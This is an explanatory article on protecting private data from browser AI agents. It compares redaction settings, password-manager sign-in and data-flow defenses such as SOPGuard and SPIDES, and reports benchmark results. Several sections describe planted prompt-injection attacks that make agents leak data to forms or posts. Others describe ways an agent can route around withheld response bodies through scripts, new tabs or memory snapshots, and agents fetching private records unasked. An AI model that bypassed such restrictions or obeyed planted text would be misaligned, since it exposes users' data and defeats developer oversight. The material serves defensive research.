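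Session tokens are hard to match with a pattern because each site chooses its own format. The example in the cookie standard, `31d4d96e407aad42`, is 16 letters and digits with no prefix, so a file version or a request number could look the same. A pattern broad enough to catch the token would also remove values that a debugging agent needs, while a narrower one would miss the token.

Filtering by name helps only when the site uses familiar names. A filter that masks the `Authorization` header will miss the same token in a header that a payroll company created for its phone app.

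Encoding also hides data from filters that search for patterns. Web software often converts data to Base64, which represents it with 64 ordinary characters. The record number `4182` becomes `NDE4Mg==`, so a filter looking for `4182` misses it. Searching for `NDE4Mg==` as well isn't enough, because Base64 converts three characters at a time and the result depends on where each group starts. If the site puts an "E" in front of the number, `E4182` becomes `RTQxODI=`, which doesn't contain the earlier code. A filter could decode everything that looks like Base64 before searching, but programmers can also compress data, encrypt it or split it between messages.

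Chromium's network log has a "heavily redacted" mode that keeps only the parameters on a permitted list (Chromium, 2025). Programmers are supposed to add a parameter only if it reveals nothing that could be sensitive, such as where a user is or which app is making the request. A new parameter therefore stays out of the log until someone decides it is safe.

### What Google's server can hide

The table gives the defaults in Chrome for Developers' list of settings as of late November 2026.

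| Setting | Default | Effect | How the agent could still obtain the employee's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header redaction | Off | Masks "sensitive network headers" | Read the response body |
| Network tools | On | Turning them off removes the request list and the request details | Run a script that requests the record again |
| JavaScript | On | Turning it off removes the script tools and blocks addresses that contain code | Read the response body with the network tools |
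| Slim mode | Off | Leaves only navigation, screenshots and scripts | Run a script that requests the record again |

Google doesn't name the headers its redaction option masks. They may be the same three that Chrome leaves out of exported recordings, or the longer set, including custom headers, that it withholds from the AI help in its developer tools. A developer can check by sending made-up values in `Cookie`, `Authorization` and a custom header from a test account and seeing which ones the agent receives.

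The JavaScript switch now lets a developer turn off scripts and keep the other debugging tools. Another Google switch turns off the whole debugging category, but according to Chrome DevTools, that category includes screenshots and page snapshots as well as scripts. Without these tools, an agent could hardly tell what was on the page.

To keep response bodies from the agent, the developer has to either turn off the network tools or write and maintain a sanitizer that sits between the server and the agent. Google lists no setting that returns headers without bodies, or only a body's field names.

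Google also lists no filter for what scripts return. sshh12's description of Claude in Chrome doesn't mention one either. The result of a script's last expression goes back to the agent automatically. The description is weak evidence about the extension today, because it dates from March and Anthropic could also filter results on its own servers.

### Playwright's secrets file

An agent can fill in a login form without being given the real password. With Playwright's MCP server, the developer can put passwords and keys in a secrets file and name each one, for example `PAYROLL_PASSWORD`. The agent uses the name as a placeholder, and the server enters the real value. If a tool result contains that value, the server replaces it before the result reaches the model.

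Until June 2026, the replacement covered page snapshots and other tool responses but not console messages, according to Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*. If the payroll site's script printed the password while the developer was testing the login, the agent received it in plain text. A user had asked in August 2025 for a system in which the model would see only placeholders. Version 0.0.77 extended the replacement to console messages.

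Bug0 sells a testing service with its own placeholder system, so it benefits when readers worry about such leaks, but it also describes the limits of the fix. The server looks for the exact text of each secret, so it can miss one that a page has encoded or split across two messages. Playwright's trace files and HAR recordings still contain full bodies and authentication headers. According to Bug0, Microsoft, which makes Playwright, calls the secrets file a convenience and doesn't guarantee it as a security boundary.

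The file also can't protect secrets created while the agent is running. When the agent logs in to the payroll site, the server issues a new session cookie. The developer couldn't have listed it in advance, so Playwright has no instruction to mask it. If the agent then retrieves a request's headers, they will probably include the cookie, even though the password stayed hidden.

A Playwright security guide hosted by Mintlify recommends saved login state as a safer alternative to the secrets file. The developer logs in once and saves the browser's cookies and local storage. Later sessions start signed in, so the agent never handles a password. However, Bug0 warns that the saved file contains working cookies and tokens in plain text, which anything with access to the file can read. That may include a coding agent with a command line.

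Some of Playwright's tools also run outside the page. Playwright warns that one of them runs code inside the server's process and recommends enabling it only for trusted clients. NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.72* records that the developers added "unsafe" to the tool's name to make the risk explicit. An agent with this tool might be able to read the secrets file directly. Even an ordinary page script could return a secret in an encoded form that the replacement doesn't recognize.

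### Letting a password manager sign in

A password manager can keep a password from the agent without having to recognize it in a tool result. 1Password for Claude is a beta feature for people who use Claude Desktop on a Mac with a paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*. 1Password describes the process:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks for a login, sometimes with a short reason.
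2. 1Password's desktop app shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose another login or refuse.
3. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through.
4. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude continues. If it succeeds, the password has already left the page.

Claude receives only the login's title, its username or email address, and the websites saved with it. 1Password keeps the approved logins encrypted in the browser's memory and discards them when the task ends, or after nine hours at most. It also hides its buttons and suggestions in any tab that an agent controls, so the agent can't click them to obtain another password.

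Keeping Claude from reading the page is stronger than text replacement, because the password's format doesn't matter. 1Password also fills in a password only on a site the user saved with that password. A fake payroll page at another address wouldn't receive the password, even if it fooled both Claude and the user.

The protection depends on the password disappearing once the form is submitted. 1Password accepts that the website and any script on its page can use a submitted password in any way. If a script prints it to the console, Claude might read it there later.

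Claude's pause may not protect the password from a second tool. If the developer has connected Google's server to the same browser, that server's network tools could later return the login request, with the password in the body. She should disconnect other debugging tools before signing in this way.

Password filling also leaves the session exposed. 1Password lists the agent's actions inside the signed-in account among the risks it accepts. Once logged in, Claude can open the employee's bank details just as it could if the employee had typed the password. The feature doesn't support credit cards or identity records, so an agent that books travel needs another way to pay.

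According to *When your user is an AI agent*, the model in Chrome's built-in agent similarly has no direct access to saved passwords, and Chrome's password manager signs in after the user confirms.

### Why withholding a body doesn't stop a determined agent

Suppose the payroll developer turns off Google's network tools to keep the employee's bank account number from her agent. The number is still in the browser, and the agent still has the use of the login. It could obtain the record in several other ways:

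- It could run a script in the page that requests the record again.
- It could open the record's address in a new tab. The browser would attach the session cookie and show the response as text. This works only if the payroll server accepts the cookie alone, because opening an address doesn't add the bearer token.
- It could look in the page's memory. Chrome for Developers announced in August 2026 that agents can read the properties of individual objects in a memory snapshot. The record may be one of those objects.
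- It could click through to the page for changing bank details, which needs the account number anyway.

The developer could turn off the script and memory tools too. To stop the agent from opening the record's address, she could use the address patterns that Google's server now supports. But a blocked pattern also applies to data that pages load. If she blocks the record's address, the payroll page can't load the record either, so the agent has nothing to debug.

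With those tools off, the agent can still click through to the bank details. A coding agent with a command line might also connect to the browser through another program without these restrictions.

Claude in Chrome has the same weakness. Its network tool leaves out response bodies, but Zenity Labs found that the agent can run scripts in the page, so it can fetch the same data.

A restriction keeps data from the agent only if it covers every route to that data. This is difficult in a browser, because the page needs the data and the agent operates the page. It is easier on the payroll company's server. If the company gives the agent a login that can read paydays but not bank details, the server refuses requests for bank details, whether they come from a click, a script or the command line. Removing unused fields from the summary page's response would help less, because the agent's login could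 still open the page that uses them.

Browser restrictions can work when the agent has very few tools. An agent that can only take screenshots of one page, without clicking, running scripts or opening URLs, can't read a hidden response body. It could report that a payday is blank but probably couldn't explain why.

### What withholding still achieves

A debugging agent fetches the details of a failing request to find the fault, and also receives any bank account number or session cookie they contain. If the tool removes these first, the agent has little reason to look for them, because agents usually aren't trying to get around a restriction.

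Masking the cookie before the agent receives it also prevents all later copies, including those in the model provider's records and the transcript on the developer's disk. To delete the copies afterwards, the developer would have to find each one, and may not control them all.

Data that never enters the context can't influence what the agent does later. An agent that has never received an employee's home address, for example, can't enter it in another site's form. In the AgentTell experiment, agents often revealed a secret that was merely on the same page as the information they needed.

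Withholding response bodies can also prevent some attacks. The fake lender's message to the payroll site, for example, never appeared on the page, so the agent would see the planted instruction only in the response body. A sanitizer that reported the message field as "text" would remove the instruction along with the private data. It wouldn't protect against instructions on the visible page.

These benefits are smaller if the agent looks for the missing data another way. The Mandalivia writer's agent used a script when the page didn't contain all the forwarding rules, and agents in GapLeak opened private records to fill an empty field. If the tool leaves out a response body without any notice, the agent might similarly fetch the complete record by script. The tool should therefore mark withheld values as deliberately hidden, and the developer should tell the agent to ask before looking elsewhere.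 Neither measure is certain to work, since agents in GapLeak sometimes disclosed private data despite strict rules.

Some settings reduce what the agent receives without hiding anything it has asked for. Playwright's server can leave page snapshots and images out of its results. NewReleases' *github ChromeDevTools/chrome-devtools-mcp chrome-devtools-mcp-v0.14.0* (2026) records a similar change to Google's server in January, which lets the clicking and typing tools skip the page snapshot. Each snapshot of the bank details page could contain the account number, so without such a setting, an agent that clicks ten times might add ten copies to its context.

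The same version of Google's server added an option to save request and response bodies to files. For the employee's record, a sanitized result is safer than a saved file, because the file still contains the bank account number and the renewed token.

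## Controlling where the agent may send what it has read

Redaction can't protect data that a task needs. If an employee asks her agent to copy her pay from the payroll site into a budgeting site, the agent has to work with the amount. But she can still limit where the agent sends it and what else it sends.

### Labels that travel with the data

Data-flow tracking, also called information-flow control, labels each piece of data when the agent reads it, usually with the data's origin. Software around the model copies the label to anything the agent derives from the data, and checks it before the agent sends anything out.

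Suppose the employee wants her yearly pay in the budgeting site:

1. The agent reads her payslip, which shows monthly pay of 2,400 and her home address. The software labels both `payroll.example`.
2. The agent multiplies 2,400 by 12. The result, 28,800, appears nowhere on the payroll site, but it inherits the payroll label.
3. The agent opens the budgeting site, and the software labels the text of its form `budget.example`.
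4. The agent tries to type 28,800 into the form. The label doesn't match the destination, so the software pauses the agent and asks the employee.
5. She approves, because this is what she asked for.
6. The agent tries to type her home address into an optional field. The software pauses it again, and this time she refuses.

A filter that searched outgoing text for "2,400" would have missed 28,800. The label catches it, but only if the software can trace 28,800 to the payslip, and a language model does not record which parts of its context it used. The software could instead label everything the agent writes with every site it has read, but this would raise many false alarms, because even a note based entirely on the budgeting site's own text would have the payroll label.

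### Trail of Bits' rule

Trail of Bits proposes a strict version of this cautious approach, an extended same-origin policy. The software records the origin of every page and attachment that tools have loaded into the conversation, counting each file as a separate origin. It uses this record to decide which requests the agent may make.

| Origins in the context | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
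| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

The agent may not make any requests once it has read content from several origins, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output. The rule doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so planted text can't override it.

But it blocks many ordinary tasks. The employee's task fails at step 3, because an agent that has read the payroll site can't open the budgeting site. Comparing the price of a kettle at two shops fails for the same reason. Web search is also a problem, because results come from many sources and a query can itself leak data. Trail of Bits would allow searches only when the context has no origin, and would count the results as several origins. Taken literally, this would let an agent search for a kettle but not open any of the results.

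Tasks on a single site, such as returning a purchase, would still work. Trail of Bits calls the proposal long-term and says it needs further research and careful design, so a finished version might allow more.

### How SOPBench measures leaks between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* measures how often agents carry private data from one origin to another. Its benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of private site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, with five places where an agent might post: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations with invented data.

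In the attack tests, the user first asks the agent to do something with private data on one site, then gives it a harmless task on a second site, such as replying to a post. On that second site, the attacker has planted instructions for the agent to reveal the data. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

Leak rates varied widely with the destination. With hand-written attacks on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, GPT-5.4 leaked data to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs and to Google Forms in 81% to 100%, depending on the private site. The difference may be because an attacker can control a whole form but only one post or comment on Reddit, and because people expect to enter information in a form. When another model refined the planted text over repeated attempts, the range for Reddit rose to between 31% and 73%.

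In manual tests of commercial browsers, with three runs for each pair of sites, ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150. These results partly fill a gap in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, which showed what Atlas could reach but not that it would obey a hidden instruction during an ordinary task. The SOPBench attacks were easier in one respect, because the user had already asked the agent to handle the private data.

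In the tests without an attack, the user asked the agent to summarize a whole page, which included a frame from a private site, and write the summary in a text box. The agent copied private data out of the frame in every run. This rate shows little about ordinary browsing, since the agent did roughly what the user asked. When the agent instead visited the two sites in turn and neither contained planted text, the researchers saw no violations. GapLeak and AgentTell found leaks without planted instructions, but their tasks gave the agent a reason to use what it had read.

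The researchers also tested five programs that try to detect planted instructions, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. For example, WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the pages with attacks but wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of clean pages, depending on the site.

### SOPGuard

The same researchers built SOPGuard, a version of data-flow tracking, into BrowserOS. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the text with the page's origin. After each response, it prompts the agent's own model to identify the new facts in the response and the saved items they came from. Each new fact receives the origins of all its sources. For example, if a fact came from items 1 and 3, its set of origins is *O*₁ ∪ *O*₃.

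Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's origins, or asks the model to infer them if the text is new. If any origin differs from the page's own, SOPGuard shows the user a pop-up that names the sites and has "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. On the employee's task, SOPGuard should behave much as described in the six steps above.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to 0.00, both with and without an attack. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so this result shows that SOPGuard stopped the transfers to ask the user for approval, but doesn't show whether a real user would have answered correctly.

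SOPGuard depends on the model tracing its sources correctly. If the model misses an origin, data can leak, and if it adds a wrong one, the user gets a needless pop-up. Human annotators listed the true origins of facts that the agent had derived from between two and ten sites, and their lists were compared with the model's. On a scale where 1 means the lists are identical, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, so SOPGuard may not work as well with weaker models. Labeling every fact with every site in the history scored much lower.

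An attacker can also try to mislead the model about where data came from. The researchers tested this by planting text meant to make the destination page look like the only source of the stolen data. In 100 sampled cases, hand-written text barely raised the violation rate. Text refined by another model raised it slightly, but took many more attempts. The rate of 0.00 is therefore a strong result on one benchmark, but not a guarantee.

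SOPGuard had little effect on how well the agent worked. BrowserOS ran three general tests of web agents and 100 harmless tasks involving two sites, both with and without SOPGuard. The comparison used three models and repeated each test five times. No difference in scores was statistically significant, and the largest was 1.2 percentage points, in SOPGuard's favor. Running time rose by between 2.07% (from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds per task) and 5.79% (from 54.9 to 58.1 seconds). The extra model calls also cost money.

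SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses a tool that writes text into a page. The check doesn't cover clicks that reveal a fact, as in AgentTell, and may not cover data that the agent puts in a web address.

### Two cases against a rule based on origins

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rule based on origins interrupts safe transfers and misses dangerous ones. It illustrates this with two cases, each run 25 times with SOPGuard.

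In the first case, the user asks the agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is real. The agent reads the offer on a deal website and looks up the regular price on a shopping search engine, so it has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. The name isn't private, but SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

In the second, a social network shows the user's private recovery email address in her account. A stranger sends her a direct message with an instruction to copy the address into her public profile. Both pages belong to the same origin, so SOPGuard requested no approval, and the agent published the address in all 25 runs.

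### How SPIDES works

SPIDES, the researchers' alternative, labels individual parts of a page instead of whole sites. The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts, and each operator adds two labels to the page's code:

- **Integrity** is "trusted" if the operator vouches for the content, and "untrusted" if someone else wrote it, such as a customer who left a review.
- **Readers** are the parties that may receive the content: the user and any sites the operator names. Public content has no restriction.

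SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

The agent's context has the same two labels and starts as trusted and public. When a page contains something that would make the context less trusted or restrict its readers, SPIDES shows the agent a numbered placeholder instead. The agent can pass the placeholder to an isolated model, which reads the real value but has no tools. The isolated model's answer becomes another placeholder. The agent can reveal a value if it needs to see it directly, but the context then takes on the value's restrictions for the rest of the task.

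These labels determine what the agent may do without the user's approval.

| Action | Condition for going ahead without approval |
|---|---|
| Read a page, the console or the list of network requests | None |
| Click, submit a form or open a page on a trusted site | Neither the context nor the data being sent contains untrusted content |
| Do the same on any other site, or fill in a field anywhere without submitting it | The same condition, or the destination is a permitted reader of everything involved |
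| Run a script | SPIDES always blocks this |

The test for permitted readers is *o* ∈ *R*ₐ ∩ *R*꜀, where *o* is the destination, *R*ₐ is the set of readers allowed to see the data being sent and *R*꜀ is the set allowed to see the context. The destination must be in both sets because anything the agent has seen may have influenced what it writes.

In the speaker case, SPIDES requested no approval in 21 of the 25 runs. The nine requests in the other four runs had causes other than the change of site, such as the agent revealing a hidden value. In the recovery email case, SPIDES stopped all 25 disclosures. It let the agent type the address into the profile because the social network was already a permitted reader, but it required approval for clicking "Save changes" because the stranger's message had made the context untrusted.

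### What SPIDES achieves and costs

The researchers built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites, to test SPIDES on 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the model had no resistance to an attacker's instructions, so whenever one reached the model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wanted.

The table combines results that Zverev and colleagues report separately for different kinds of task and attack. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the models.

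| Model | Tasks completed with no defense | With SOPGuard | With SPIDES | Successful attacks with no defense | With SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% |

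With three of the models, the agent's task completion rate was 5 to 11 percentage points lower with SPIDES than with no defense. With Opus 5.5, the rate was higher with SPIDES, partly because Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes blocked the model when it read login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material. That gain may not appear on other tasks.

Hiding untrusted content without tracking it was less effective. An earlier defense called UCM also uses an isolated model, but passes that model's answers to the agent without labels. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but when attackers planted false data that the task relied on, between 43% and 63% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

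SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of a task. The researchers estimate that a run costs $0.37 to $1.42, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an agent with no defense. The estimates use full prices for all input, so actual costs could be lower.

The larger burden falls on website operators, who have to label their pages and keep the labels correct. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But a mistake in a privacy label could expose data, and the site's operator might not notice. SPIDES also assumes that the user has accounts only on sites she has listed as trusted. If she forgets to list her bank, SPIDES treats her balance as public.

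SPIDES would suit the payroll developer poorly. It labels the output of network tools as untrusted and readable only by the user, so the agent at first sees only a placeholder. If the agent reveals the output to find the fault, it needs approval for every later click on the payroll site and every form field it fills in. The agent also can't run any scripts.

### What can be said for SOPGuard

SOPGuard needs no cooperation from websites, so a browser company could add it without waiting for banks and shops to label their pages. SPIDES, by contrast, protects a private page only after the page's operator has labeled it.

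MicroNet also tests SOPGuard mostly on attacks it wasn't designed to stop. Of the 56 attacks, 28 are meant to make the agent take a harmful action, 11 to leak data within one site, and only 17 to send private data to another origin. The recovery email case is a real danger, but the browser's same-origin policy wouldn't prevent that kind of leak either.

The success rates against SOPGuard also don't estimate how often such attacks would work in practice, because the researchers assumed that the model follows every planted instruction it reads. This is a fair way to compare guarantees, since it removes the effect of the model's training. But a company would normally use SOPGuard with a model that refuses most such instructions.

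SOPGuard protects the user better than SPIDES in one respect. SPIDES lets an agent send private data anywhere if no untrusted content has influenced it, on the assumption that the agent is then doing what the user wants. Suppose the employee has listed both the payroll site and the budgeting site as trusted. SPIDES would let the agent enter her yearly pay without interrupting her, which is an advantage over SOPGuard, but it would also let the agent type her home address into the optional field. SOPGuard would pause before both entries. GapLeak's agents disclosed private data in forms that contained no planted instructions, so the assumption behind SPIDES does not always hold.

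### Chrome's limits on the agent

Google has built a simpler kind of limit into Chrome's auto browse feature, which lets an agent act on websites. The feature launched on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, describes the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

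Chrome's design gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can only read pages from the first set, but it can read and act on pages from the second. Before Chrome adds a new origin, a separate check that never sees untrusted web content decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. Chrome doesn't show the model frames, such as advertisements, that come from origins outside these sets.

The first version tracked only the set of origins where the agent could act. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini could read a frame from another origin, so the reading limit was either missing or didn't cover what they tested. In August, Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) that Google was extending its isolation of websites by limiting agents to relevant origins, but didn't specify whether it was using separate sets for reading and acting.

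Origin sets limit which sites can exchange data, but not what data those sites exchange. The employee's task needs both the payroll site and the budgeting site, so Chrome would put both in the set. The origin limit alone wouldn't stop the agent from entering her home address along with her pay on the budgeting site. It would keep the agent away from her email and from an attacker's unrelated site.

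Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones. This should block the attack in which an agent puts a stolen name in an address and opens it. It wouldn't stop the kind of leak that AgentTell measured, because a help page for Premium customers has a known, public address.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out and rejects those that don't serve the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, not the raw web page, so text on the page can't instruct it directly. In Hossen's experiment, the user asked for a summary and the agent approved a stranger's access to her account. A critic would have good reason to reject that click. A harmful action would be harder to recognize if it resembled the task, such as adding one more detail to a form the user wanted completed.

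After a rejection, the main model can try another plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. Google offers rewards of up to $20,000 to researchers who break through these limits. Parker says that Google measures its defenses with simulated attacks, but gives no success rates, so readers can't compare the defenses with SOPGuard or SPIDES.

These protections apply to Chrome's own agent. Agents from other companies often control the browser through automation protocols that have few restrictions. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reports that Chromium engineers have proposed restricted sessions for one such protocol, WebDriver BiDi. An agent would start with default permissions and have to request any others. A list would specify which sites it can visit, which commands it can send and which browser events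 it can receive, either everywhere or in particular tabs. The user could withdraw a permission, pause the session or stop the agent.

Such a list could let the payroll developer's agent click on the payroll site but not receive events that report network traffic. The work is at an early stage. The engineers acknowledge that permission to click covers every kind of button, and the software can't tell an ordinary button from one that deletes data.

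### Asking the user

SOPGuard, SPIDES and Chrome all ask the user when their rules can't determine whether an action is safe. The user often has information the software lacks, such as whether she wants her pay entered in the budgeting site. But asking her works only if she understands the question and is still attentive when it appears.

In their default forms, SOPGuard requested 0.22 approvals per completed task in the MicroNet tests, and SPIDES requested 1.84. If the agent encounters a planted instruction in one task out of 1,000, a user would answer about 220 harmless requests from SOPGuard, or 1,840 from SPIDES, for each planted instruction. After approving hundreds of harmless requests, many people would probably stop reading them.

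SPIDES requests more approvals because it guards against more kinds of harm. To compare the defenses under the same guarantees, Zverev and colleagues made the others request approval wherever they needed it to match SPIDES. SPIDES then completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model, as long as the user gave no more than eight approvals per task.

The researchers assumed an ideal user who always distinguishes a safe request from a harmful one. The tests of SOPGuard didn't measure how well people answer its pop-ups, so the evidence for approval fatigue is indirect. Trail of Bits expects users to accept long previews of what the model will read without checking them, which it calls "security theater".

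SOPGuard's pop-up names the two sites. If it doesn't also show the text, the employee would see the same question for her yearly pay and for her home address, and might approve the second because she had just approved the first. A better pop-up would show the exact text and the field it will go into.

Chrome asks users to confirm types of action, not data flows. The agent needs the user's permission to open certain sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and to sign in with a saved password. It is also supposed to stop before purchases, payments and messages. These requests are probably rarer and easier to understand than questions about origins, but they may not cover the agent entering a home address in an optional field.

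For some of these actions, Chrome's agent asks the user to complete the step herself, for example on a payment page. This takes longer than clicking "Approve", but she has to act on the page itself, so she is more likely to notice a wrong amount or recipient.
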